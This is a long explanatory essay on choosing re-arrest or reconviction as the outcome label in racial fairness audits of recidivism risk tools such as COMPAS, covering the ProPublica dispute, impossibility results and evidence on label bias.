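# Re-arrest and reconviction as outcome labels in fairness audits of recidivism risk tools

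## Risk tools, outcome labels and the measures an audit uses

A recidivism risk tool is a scoring rule or statistical model that estimates the chance that a person who has been arrested or convicted will commit a new offence. Judges receive the score when they set bail or pass sentence, parole boards when they consider release, and probation officers when they decide how closely to supervise someone. By the mid-2010s many American courts used such tools. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that officials in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, used the scores to set bond amounts and that judges in nine states received them at sentencing.

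A high score usually counts against the person. But federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to plan supervision and reduce risk, and Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a high score in such a setting may be closer to a benefit than a penalty.

A fairness audit checks whether a tool's scores match later outcomes equally well in different groups, most often racial groups. The auditor takes people whom the tool scored some years ago, follows them for a fixed period after release or sentence (the follow-up window, often two years) and compares each score with whether a particular event, such as re-arrest or reconviction, was recorded. This event is called the label, or outcome measure. It stands in for reoffending itself because official records are incomplete. For example, a burglary that is never solved does not appear in the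 burglar's file.

Most audits use one of two labels. The re-arrest label, R, is 1 if police arrest the person for a new offence within the follow-up window, and 0 otherwise. The reconviction label, C, is 1 if a new offence within the window leads to a conviction, and 0 otherwise. Both are proxies for reoffending, O, which is 1 if the person commits a new offence within the window, whether or not any record shows it. A hidden recidivist is someone who reoffends but whose label is 0.

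### From an offence to a prison sentence

Between an offence and a conviction lie several steps, and cases drop out at each of them.

Police first have to learn of the offence. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate from a survey of US households that police received reports of about 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property victimisations. Police then have to find someone to arrest. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes that year. Police clear a crime by making an arrest for it or by closing it by "exceptional means", as when the suspect has died.

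Multiplying the two property figures suggests that roughly one property offence in twenty ends in an arrest. For violence, the FBI's total leaves out simple assault, while the survey's includes it. Without simple assault, the survey's reporting rate rises to about 60%, and the product is a little under three in ten. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different years and use definitions that do not quite match. They also describe offences, whereas an audit needs the arrest probability, r, which is the chance that a person who reoffends has a new arrest within the window. This can be much higher than the rate for a single offence, because one person may commit several. If someone commits ten burglaries, each with an independent one-in-twenty risk of arrest, they have about a 40% chance of at least one arrest.

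An arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime. Police need only probable cause to make one, and prosecutors decide afterwards whether the evidence is strong enough for charges, according to the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Anatomy of the criminal justice system*. Police sometimes arrest a suspect and then determine that no crime took place, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Justice System*, so R can be 1 although O is 0. A flowchart on the California Attorney General's website shows that people can also leave the process after arrest through release without prosecution, dropped or dismissed charges, or diversion out of the ordinary court process. Those who remain plead guilty or go to trial. A court passes sentence only after a conviction, and the sentence need not be prison.

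The auditor measures R at the arrest and C at the conviction. Other labels use other points on this path, such as a new charge, which comes between the two, or a return to prison, which comes after both. A later label leaves out people whose cases ended before that point, including some who had not offended and others who had but whose cases collapsed. The conviction probability, k, is the chance that a person's new arrest leads to a conviction, and like r it can differ between groups.

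### The measures, from one table

Suppose a tool scores 100 people and flags 40 as high risk. Two years later, 50 of the 100 have been arrested again.

| | New arrest (R = 1) | No new arrest (R = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Four of the measures are simple fractions of these counts.

- The base rate (p) is the share of the group whose label is 1. Here it is 50 out of 100, or 50%.
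- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with label 0 whom the tool flagged: 10 out of 50, or 20%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with label 1 whom the tool did not flag: 20 out of 50, or 40%.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people whose label is 1: 30 out of 40, or 75%.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it did not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who had the outcome. An audit calculates each measure separately for every group and compares the results. A tool has error-rate balance when FPR and FNR are both equal across groups, and predictive parity when PPV is equal.

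Calibration extends the forward-looking comparison to every score, including low ones. A tool is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same rate of the labelled event in every group. The table has only two scores, flagged and not flagged, with arrest rates of 75% and 33%. A second group would have to have the same two rates for the tool to be calibrated. Some authors also require scores to match actual rates, so that a score of 0.75 goes with a rate of 75%.

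The last measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen person with label 1 has a higher score than a randomly chosen person with label 0, with ties counting as half. The table contains 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs. In 1,200 of them the person with the new arrest has the higher score, and 1,100 are ties, so the AUC is (1,200 + 550) / 2,500 = 0.70. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

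All of these figures depend on the label, which determines each person's column, while the tool determines the row. The ten "false positives" are people whom the tool flagged and who have no new arrest on record, though they may still have offended. If the auditor replaces R with C, people move from the left column to the right, but their rows stay the same.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known fairness audit of a risk tool examined COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 2016. COMPAS is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called Equivant. It scores each person from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

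Reporters at ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept only the 11,757 people with a pretrial score because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then searched the county clerk's criminal records for each person, by name and date of birth, up to April 2016. The resulting file became a standard test case for research on algorithmic fairness. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) examined errors in its processing.

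For most of the analysis, the reporters defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years. They excluded traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes that predated the COMPAS assessment. They based this definition on Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the score as a forecast of a new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years, but they could get only arrests and charges from the county's files. Northpointe had faced the same limit in its own 2009 validation study, where it counted fingerprintable arrests that came with a charge and a filing, a label set at a slightly later stage of the criminal process than arrest alone. In the news story, Angwin and colleagues described the benchmark as new charges.

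The reporters counted errors among the 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up, treating any score of 5 or more as a flag. The table shows their counts for Black and white defendants and the measures calculated from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
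| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (p) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants, and among people with a new arrest, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica found a similar gap on a separate COMPAS scale for violence, using arrests for violent crime as the label. The FPR was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Only a fifth of the people flagged by that scale were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

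How much a gap in FPR matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova works through a simple policy in which everyone with a flag gets the longest sentence in a range and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people with label 0, the difference between two groups' average sentences is then the width of the range multiplied by the difference in FPR. With ProPublica's rates and a range of zero to twelve months, Black defendants with no new arrest would get sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest. Longer criminal records do not account for the whole gap. Chouldechova found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

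Northpointe rejected ProPublica's conclusion, arguing mainly that COMPAS had predictive parity, meaning that flagged defendants had about the same chance of a new arrest whatever their race. ProPublica's own table supports this fairly well, with rates of 63% and 59%. Northpointe also objected to the samples. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended including people with less than two years of follow-up in one part of the analysis, arguing that the statistical method used there accounts for time at risk.

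In September 2016, three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. One of them worked at the federal courts' administrative office, which had developed the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. They reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants, using the standards psychologists use to detect bias in educational and psychological tests. Under these standards, a given score should go with the same average outcome in each group, and on the whole it did. In the low category, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants were rearrested, compared with 56% and 53% in the medium category and 75% and 73% in the high category. In a regression controlling for score, age and sex, race did not add a statistically significant amount to the prediction. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and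 0.69 for white defendants.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scale on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had designed it for people under supervision after their cases had ended. That is a fair point against a general verdict on COMPAS, but a weaker one against a verdict on how Broward County used it. They criticized ProPublica for combining three risk categories into two, and recalculated the error rates with the dividing line in each of the two possible places. Black defendants had the higher FPR both times. With medium and high scores together as the flag, it was 42% for Black and 22% for white defendants; with high scores alone, it was 14% and 5%. The reply therefore did not refute the disparity in error rates, but disputed whether it is evidence of bias in the tool.

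### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right. Within a few months, researchers had shown that the two findings almost had to occur together.

Chouldechova's version of the result uses a single equation, which follows from the two-by-two table. Among flagged people, the ratio of label 0 to label 1 is (1 − PPV) / PPV. The same ratio can be written with the error rates, because the flagged people with label 0 make up a share FPR × (1 − p) of the group and the flagged people with label 1 make up a share (1 − FNR) × p. Setting the two expressions equal gives

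FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR. For example, suppose we compare the group of 100 from the earlier table with a second group of 100 in which the scores mean the same thing. In both groups, 75% of flagged people and a third of the others have a new arrest. In the second group, the tool flags 16 people, 12 of whom have a new arrest, and 28 of the 84 unflagged people also have one. The second group's base rate is 40%, compared with 50% in the first. Its FPR is about 7% rather than 20%, and its FNR is 70% rather than 40%.

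In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if both groups had the same PPV and FNR as white defendants, the equation gives an FPR of about 38% for Black defendants, against 23% for white defendants. Chouldechova also calculated that, to close that gap while keeping PPV equal, the tool would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest.

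Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. In place of error rates they use average scores. Let x be the average score of people with label 0 and y the average score of people with label 1, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. If the scores are calibrated in the stricter sense, the scores in each group add up to the number of people in it with label 1. Dividing by the size of the group gives

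(1 − p)x + py = p.

Each base rate gives a different line in x and y. Two such lines cross only where x = 0 and y = 1, which describes a tool that is never wrong. An imperfect tool can satisfy both calibration and equal average scores only when the base rates are equal. The result also holds approximately: if a tool comes close to meeting all the conditions, either it is close to perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The same is true when a human judge assigns the scores.

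The proofs work for arrests, convictions or any other yes-or-no outcome, and they require only that base rates differ between groups. In the COMPAS dispute, the base rates were arrest rates. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as "future arrest", and Flores and colleagues wrote that racial differences in re-arrest reflect the behaviour of both defendants and the criminal justice system. The Broward County data are not enough to determine how much each contributes. At the end of her paper, Chouldechova wrote that the outcome of real interest is reoffence, that many offenders are never identified, and that a fairness audit's findings may be misleading if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

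## Deciding what the label is supposed to stand for

An auditor's choice between re-arrest and reconviction depends on what the tool should predict. A judge who reads that a defendant is "high risk" might take it to mean that the defendant will commit another crime, be arrested again, be convicted again, or seriously hurt someone. Only re-arrest and reconviction match an official record exactly.

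| Question about the person | Closest record | Gap between the record and the question |
|---|---|---|
| Will they commit another offence? | None; R and C both stand in for it | Undetected offences, and arrests or convictions of innocent people |
| Will police arrest them again? | R | Clerical errors only |
| Will a court find them guilty again? | C | Clerical errors only |
| Will they seriously harm someone? | Arrests or convictions for a list of serious offences | Undetected or unproven harm, and harm from offences outside the list |

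If the question is whether a tool predicts arrests equally well in each group, R has no label bias, however unfairly police made the arrests. Label bias appears only when the auditor treats the arrests as evidence of offending. People often do this without noticing. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) points out that most risk tools measure the likelihood of arrest, although their developers call the outcome "recidivism" or "new criminal activity".

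Sometimes the outcome of interest is the return to the system itself. *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), a National Academies expert committee's report on measuring outcomes after prison, notes that officials have long used readmissions to forecast prison populations. For that purpose, they need to count everyone who comes back, whatever the reason. Detention is different because courts justify it by what the person might do. A forecast that police will probably arrest someone is a poor reason to detain them unless the arrest would be good evidence of a crime.

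### Matching the label to the decision

Before trial, the concern is usually public safety. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* concludes that a pretrial tool should predict an offence serious enough to justify detention, and that arrest or conviction for any offence is too broad. The report also objects to scores that combine the risk of a new arrest with the risk of missing a court date. People miss court for many reasons, including family emergencies and lack of transport, and a text reminder or help with bus fare may work better than detention. An audit label that merges the two outcomes is hard to interpret for the same reason.

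A pretrial judge has to weigh the risk between release and the end of the case, which may be much less than two years. An audit with a two-year follow-up window also counts arrests after the case ends, which the decision to detain or release could not have prevented.

A sentencing judge considers a longer period, and the Partnership on AI argues that the risk of a missed court date should play no part in sentencing. A high score may also add to a person's punishment, which strengthens the case for counting only serious or proven offences.

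A broader label is reasonable when the tool is used to decide how closely to supervise people. A probation officer deciding whom to see more often has reason to care about minor trouble, and an unnecessary appointment does less harm than an unnecessary year in prison. But supervision also affects the records. If officers watch people with high scores more closely and therefore discover more of their offences and broken rules, the tool will look more accurate than it is, because the score has helped to produce the label.

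Breaches of supervision conditions are hard to classify. The National Academies describe an analysis of more than 265,000 parole violations in California in 2003 and 2004. About 35% were non-criminal breaches, while 65% involved alleged violations of the state's penal code. Excluding every breach would therefore leave out many possible crimes, but including them all would count missed appointments as reoffending.

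### The case for arrests

The classic argument for using re-arrest comes from the criminologist Thorsten Sellin, who wrote in 1931 that a crime statistic loses value as an index of crime with each procedural step away from the crime itself. A case may end because a witness moves away or a prosecutor has too many files, even though an offence took place. By this rule, police reports are a better index than arrests, arrests are better than convictions, and convictions are better than prison admissions.

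Sellin was interested in measuring crime across a city or a country, which can be done without knowing who committed each offence. An auditor has to know this because each label in a fairness audit belongs to a person. A burglary report usually names no suspect, so for many offences an arrest is the earliest record an auditor can use.

Using reconviction instead of re-arrest as the label counts far fewer people as recidivists. The National Academies' report includes Bureau of Justice Statistics figures for people who left prison in 34 states in 2012. Within five years, 70.8% had a new arrest and 54.4% had a new conviction, although the conviction figure covers only 31 of the states. If everyone in that gap of about 16 percentage points had reoffended, the reconviction label would wrongly count them as people who had not.

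Arrests also appear on record sooner. After one year, the share of people with a conviction in the same figures was 62% of the share with an arrest. After five years, it was 77%. Part of this rise must come from people who were arrested several times and so had several chances of conviction, but court delay probably contributes. Das and Butts (2026) warn in *Recidivism*, a paper for John Jay College, that slow courts make reconviction harder to compare over time and between places. They also cite a study of federal probationers in which the median time to a new arrest, among those who had one within eight years, was 21 months. Few courts would finish a case that began at 21 months before a two-year window closed. C avoids this problem if the auditor uses the date of the offence rather than the date of the conviction, but the auditor then has to wait for the courts.

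Some writers extend Sellin's rule from lost cases to racial bias. Lindquist's 2021 brief for the National Reentry Resource Center, *Racial Equity Considerations When Using Recidivism as a Core Outcome*, argues that bias accumulates from arrest to imprisonment. If police arrest too many people from one group, prosecutors and judges start with a skewed set of cases and may add bias of their own. Return to prison would therefore be the most biased label.

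This is plausible, but it holds only if later decisions disadvantage the same group as the arrests do. If police arrest 60% of reoffenders in a heavily policed group and 40% in another, and courts convict half of those arrested in the first group and three-quarters in the second, then 30% of reoffenders in each group are convicted. C would then be the more even label, despite coming later. This could happen if police arrested people in the heavily policed group on weaker evidence and prosecutors dropped more of their cases.

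Among people released from prison in 2012, Black people's five-year rates of arrest, conviction and return to prison were each about 5% to 6% higher than white people's, so the gap did not grow steadily from one stage to the next. The label mattered much more for the small group of Asian and Native Hawaiian people, whose arrest rate was 7% below the white rate and whose conviction rate was 27% below it. None of these differences measures bias, because nobody knows how many people in each group reoffended.

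### The case for convictions

An arrest is an unproven accusation, while a conviction requires a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Counting every arrest as recidivism records some people as offenders on evidence that no court has accepted, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

Suppose a tool flags a man as high risk, and police arrest him for a robbery but release him when they realise they have the wrong person. An audit that uses re-arrest as its label counts the flag as a correct prediction, while one that uses reconviction rightly counts it as a false positive. If police make more such mistakes in one group, an audit based on re-arrest will miss more of the tool's false positives in that group.

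The presumption of innocence, however, is a legal rule about how the state must treat a defendant, chiefly by making the prosecution prove its case. It does not imply that everyone without a conviction is innocent. An audit does not punish anyone, and a researcher can reasonably use arrests to estimate how much crime a group of people committed. The presumption is a stronger objection to a tool fitted to arrest records, because unproven accusations against some people may raise the scores, and perhaps the sentences, of others who resemble them.

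Convictions also contain errors. When a man assaults his partner and prosecutors drop the case because she will not testify, an auditor using C would classify him as not having reoffended and mark a correct warning about him as a false positive. Most convictions come from plea bargains, and the National Academies note that the offence on record may be more or less serious than what the person did. Some convictions are wrongful, and the Partnership on AI notes that wrongful conviction rates differ between demographic groups.

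The National Academies' committee concluded that nobody knows which is the larger problem, the innocent people whom re-arrest counts as reoffenders or the reoffenders whom reconviction leaves out.

Errors in a label can distort an audit even if they cancel out in the base rate, because they count particular people under the wrong outcome. In the table in the previous section, the tool flagged 40 of 100 people, and 50 of the 100 had a new arrest. Suppose that five of the flagged people with an arrest had done nothing, while five unflagged people reoffended without being caught. The share who reoffended is still 50%, the same as the arrest rate. But measured against actual reoffending, the tool's FPR is 30% rather than 20%, and its FNR is 50% rather than 40%.

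### The case for counting only serious offences

Many arrests are for conduct that few people would jail someone to prevent. In the 2012 release group, 54% were arrested within five years for a new public order offence, such as disorderly conduct, a liquor violation, a missed court date or a breach of parole. Only 28% were arrested for a new violent offence. Mayson argues that "any arrest" is a bad target because the typical offence is too minor to indicate much about danger, and because arrests are racially skewed enough to mislead. Tools should predict something closer to the harm the public wants to avoid.

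The harm that the label should stand for is harder to define. Mayson favours violent crime as the outcome to predict, but asks whether it includes burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving, and whether serious financial crime deserves equal concern. Including financial crime would affect racial disparities, since white men are overrepresented among the senior financial staff who are in a position to commit the largest frauds. Even a "violent" category may consist mostly of less serious offences. In the 2012 release group, 21.6% had a new arrest for assault, compared with 4.8% for robbery, 1.4% for rape or sexual assault and 0.8% for homicide.

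A narrow label also leaves the auditor with few positive cases. At a rate of 0.8%, a group of 1,000 people contains about eight with label 1, and the FNR would depend on how the tool scored those eight. Narrow outcomes such as violence are also hard to predict. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission decided it could not predict violence accurately enough to justify giving the scores to judges, and most people flagged by the COMPAS violence scale in Broward County had no arrest for violence within two years.

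The Office of Justice Programs brief nevertheless recommends arrest for violent crime as the least biased official measure, on the grounds that victims are more likely to report violence and police have less discretion over it than over drug or public order offences (the next section examines the evidence). Mayson is more cautious, pointing out that if white communities report domestic violence less often, for example, arrests could match reports perfectly and still understate violence by white people.

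An auditor could also weight offences by harm instead of dividing them into serious and minor ones. In *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud object to counting all crimes equally and propose weights based on the starting points in sentencing guidelines. FPR and FNR require a yes-or-no label, so an auditor using these weights would have to compare the average harm recorded for people with the same score in each group, much as in a calibration test. Undetected offences would still have a weight of zero.

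### Distorted records and real differences

A better label can help with only some kinds of disparity. Mayson distinguishes two explanations for a racial gap in arrests, both of which can be true. The records may be distorted because police arrest people in one group more often for the same conduct. Or the groups may differ in how often they commit the offence, which Mayson attributes to segregation, poverty and unequal opportunity rather than to any innate tendency.

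Arrest figures alone cannot show whether a racial gap in arrests reflects policing or behaviour. Mayson calculates that in 2017 the Black arrest rate in the United States was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. Surveys find similar rates of marijuana use in both groups, so there is good reason to suspect that marijuana arrests give a distorted picture of offending. The answer is less clear for other offences, and Mayson takes no position on whether the higher Black arrest rate for violence in Broward County reflected policing or behaviour.

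The general re-arrest rates in Broward County, 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants, are consistent with very different rates of reoffending. If we ignore arrests of innocent people, 60% of each group could have reoffended, with police catching 86% of the Black reoffenders but only 66% of the white ones. Or 64% of Black and 49% of white defendants could have reoffended, with police catching 80% of reoffenders in both groups. The audit's table would be identical in both cases, even though R has severe label bias in the first and none in the second.

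A different label may reduce the disparity if the records are distorted, but if the underlying rates differ, an accurate tool will reproduce the difference whatever the label. In that case, Mayson thinks officials should change how they respond to risk, for instance by offering support instead of detention. Mayson also opposes adjusting the data to match an assumed rate of offending, since the size of the distortion is rarely known. If no available record fairly represents the harm, courts should stop using those records to predict it.

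Eckhouse, Lum and colleagues (2019), in *Layers of Bias*, reach a similar position through a different argument. They divide the debate into three layers. The top layer covers the statistical measures of fairness and the trade-offs between them. The middle layer covers biases in the data, which can affect both the scores and the outcomes used to check them. The bottom layer is the question of whether it is fair to make decisions about individuals from information about groups. They argue that each layer depends on those below it, so fairness at the top is irrelevant without assurances about the lower layers.

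"Irrelevant" is too strong for some purposes. An audit that uses R can still establish whether the tool predicts arrests equally well across groups, which matters if arrests do harm, as when someone loses a job after a night in custody. Outside evidence may also put an upper bound on the distortion. But Eckhouse and colleagues are right that equal error rates against a biased label do not establish equal error rates against reoffending, and further analysis of the same table cannot fix that.

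An auditor can't simply follow Mayson's advice to stop, either, because a court that already uses a tool will probably keep using it while the argument goes on, and without an audit nobody would learn even how its scores relate to arrests. Results under more than one label can be informative. The National Academies cite a 2017 study by Harding and colleagues, who found that imprisonment had no effect on later convictions but did affect later returns to prison. They traced the difference to technical violations of parole. Either measure alone would have given a misleading answer about whether prison changed people's behaviour.

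### What the guidance asks for

No official body has settled on one label. The National Institute of Justice, the US Department of Justice's research agency, warns in *Measuring Recidivism* that arrest data alone cannot measure recidivism accurately because some crime goes undiscovered. It lists interviews, arrests, convictions, supervision violations and returns to custody as possible measures. Das and Butts also find no universal standard. Police track arrests, probation offices track revocations and prisons track readmissions, because each agency uses the records it already has.

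Most of the guidance concerns disclosure. The National Academies recommend that researchers name the exact official action they count, explain the limits of the data, and add measures of how often people offend and how seriously. The Office of Justice Programs brief asks evaluators to explain specifically what possible racial bias would mean for their findings. It also recommends confidential self-report surveys, with questions that describe behaviour in plain language instead of legal categories. Such surveys can reveal offences unknown to police, but people may forget or lie.

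The Partnership on AI sets a higher standard, which is that developers should correct their data against a second source, such as a victim survey, and have an accepted method for checking that the correction worked. When it wrote its report, it knew of no risk tool that met this standard.

Das and Butts would go further and make recidivism one measure among several, alongside housing, employment and other signs that a person's life is improving. This makes sense for judging a rehabilitation programme, whose staff may be trying to achieve all of those things. It is less useful for a fairness audit, because a score presented as a forecast of crime has to be tested against some measure of crime, and a measure of housing can't replace that.

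Auditors should write down the target, the label and their reasons for choosing that label before calculating any results. Otherwise they can easily try several labels and then justify the one that gives the result they prefer. In Broward County, an auditor might have written that the county used the scores mainly for pretrial release, that the relevant danger was serious crime before trial, and that the label was almost any new arrest within two years. This would have made it clear that the label covered a longer period and more trivial conduct than the decision required.

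## Checking how well re-arrest tracks offending

An auditor who uses re-arrest to measure reoffending needs to know how often the two differ, and in which groups. Victims may not report an offence, and police may not witness or solve it, or may arrest the wrong person. These errors create label bias when they are more common in one group than another. Researchers have found large differences in error rates between groups for some offences, but the differences do not all go in the same direction.

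### Offences that victims report

Police usually depend on victims or witnesses to report theft, burglary and most violence, but reporting rates vary by crime. Tapp and Coen estimate that 75% of motor vehicle thefts in 2024 were reported to police, compared with 41% of burglaries and 25% of other household thefts. People who don't report a crime may fear reprisal, expect no help from the police, or think the matter is private or too trivial.

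The figures for particular violent crimes are less stable. The estimated share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, while the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. Victims' reporting habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. In 2024 only half of the usual sample answered the questionnaire behind these estimates, so the figures for less common crimes are noisy.

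Half of the NCVS sample answered a redesigned questionnaire and reported more crime than the half that answered the old one. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives a 2024 rate of 28.7 violent victimisations per 1,000 people from the new questions, compared with 23.3 from the old. For rape and sexual assault, the rates were 3.2 from the new questions and 2.0 from the old. An auditor who divided the same number of violent arrests by the newer figure for violent victimisation would estimate a chance of arrest about a fifth lower.

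Police solve a larger share of the offences they know about in some years than in others. In *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher puts the share of US murders that police cleared at around 50% in 2021 and 2022 and 66.5% in 2025. If clearance rates for other crimes rose similarly, an audit of people released in 2021 would find fewer recidivists than an audit of people released in 2024 who behaved identically.

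### Offences that police find for themselves

Drug possession and drink-driving usually have no victim to report them. Officers find them on patrol, in traffic stops and during searches, so the chance of arrest depends on where officers go, whom they stop and how visible the conduct is.

Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, measured the result for marijuana. They counted incidents in police records from 2017 to 2019 in which the only offences were using, buying or possessing the drug. They then estimated how much marijuana people in each county used, from a yearly federal survey that asks respondents on how many of the past 30 days they did so. The survey does not give respondents' counties, so the researchers applied national rates of use for each combination of age, sex, race and poverty status to the county's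 population. For each county they calculated

enforcement ratio = (I_B / C_B) / (I_W / C_W),

where I is the number of recorded incidents, C is the estimated number of days of use, and the subscripts stand for Black and white people. A ratio of 1 means no disparity.

The ratio was above 2 in 1,494 of 2,083 counties, above 5 in 734, and below 0.8 in only 38. Many counties have few incidents, but in 1,118 counties the whole 95% confidence interval was above 2.

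Buying habits may explain part of this. Among male users aged 18 to 25 who lived above the poverty line, Black users bought marijuana on an average of 10 days a month and white users on 7. About 35% of the Black users bought it in a public place, compared with 20% of the white users. When Butcher and colleagues replaced days of use with days of purchase in public, the number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell to 574, and the number below 0.8 rose to 372. The national ratio was also higher for incidents in the street (about 3.5) than for incidents in homes (2.5).

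The cause matters to anyone asking whether police discriminate, but an auditor has the narrower question of whether R measures reoffending accurately. Two men who possess marijuana have both committed an offence. If police are more likely to catch the one who buys it in a park, R is a biased measure of reoffending, whether or not any officer acted unfairly.

Legalising marijuana does not necessarily lower the enforcement ratio. In six states that legalised it between 2012 and 2018, police recorded fewer incidents afterwards, but the ratio rose about one and a half times as fast as in states that kept the ban. Public use, which may be more common among Black users, remained illegal.

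Butcher and colleagues found similar disparities for alcohol. Black people's enforcement rate was more than twice white people's in 73% of counties for drink-driving and in 62% for drunkenness. In Mayson's figures, however, these were among the few offences where the national Black arrest rate was less than double the white rate. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Mayson divided arrests by population, while Butcher and colleagues divided by estimated offending, and their percentages count small and large counties equally.

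Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, compared self-reported offending with arrests as part of a project to simulate unrecorded crimes. Using the same federal survey for 1992 to 2019, they calculated how many respondents who admitted using drugs, selling drugs or driving under the influence in the past year had been arrested. Black and Hispanic men were more likely to have been arrested than white men who admitted the same conduct. The racial gaps were generally smaller among women.

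Errors in self-reports also vary with the offence. According to *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime*, people are less willing to admit sexual offences and fraud and more likely to exaggerate violence. Some evidence suggests that Black respondents under-report marijuana use more than white respondents do, which would inflate the enforcement ratio. However, Butcher and colleagues judge the likely effect too small to explain their findings.

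A more serious problem for an audit is that these surveys sample the general population and can miss people who are in jail or destitute. Risk tools score many of these people. A man on probation who is known to local officers may have a very different chance of arrest from a student who uses the same drug, and a national survey gives little indication of how different.

### Violent arrests as a neutral proxy

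Because of these distortions, several researchers have tested risk tools against arrests for violence alone. They argue that victims' descriptions of violent offenders roughly match the racial make-up of the people police arrest, and that police records do not show higher arrest rates for Black violent offenders than for white ones. They also argue, as does the Office of Justice Programs brief, that officers have less discretion over arrests for violence.

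*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) provides the best recent evidence for the first argument. Beck, a statistician at the Bureau of Justice Statistics, compared the FBI's arrest figures with interviews in about 151,000 households, in which victims described their attackers. The comparison excludes murder because the interviews rely on victims' own accounts. Serious violence here means rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault.

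| | Share of offenders, from victims | Share of offenders in incidents reported to police | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfatal violence: white | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| All nonfatal violence: Black | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| All nonfatal violence: Hispanic | 14.2% | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| Serious violence: white | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Serious violence: Black | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |
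| Serious violence: Hispanic | 15.5% | 12.0% | 21.4% |

For serious violence, Beck found no statistically significant difference between the share of offenders whom victims described as white or Black and each group's share of arrests. This is good support for using arrests for serious violence to compare those two groups, at least nationally.

The match is looser when simple assault is included. Dividing each group's share of arrests by its share of offenders gives 1.14 for Black people and 0.88 for white people, which implies about 30% more arrests per Black offender than per white offender. Among incidents reported to police, both ratios are 0.95. The sampling error is considerable, and the difference between Black people's share of arrests and their share of offenders is not statistically significant on its own. But the pattern suggests that the gap arises when people decide whether to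 call the police, so even-handed policing of reported violence would not remove it from R.

The neutrality argument is weaker for Hispanic people, who made up 21% of arrests for serious violence but 16% of the offenders that victims described. Victims could not tell whether the offender was Hispanic in about one incident in ten, which may explain some of the difference.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that re-arrest data magnify racial disparities instead of reflecting actual risk. They add that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, since reliable data exist only on arrests. For violence, this overlooks the victim survey, which does not depend on police records. In Beck's figures, victims described 29% of violent offenders as Black, when Black people were about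 13% of the population. Their point is much stronger for drug offences, where no victim can describe the offender. Population figures also can't establish how often the people in a particular audit reoffend, because those people have all been arrested or convicted before.

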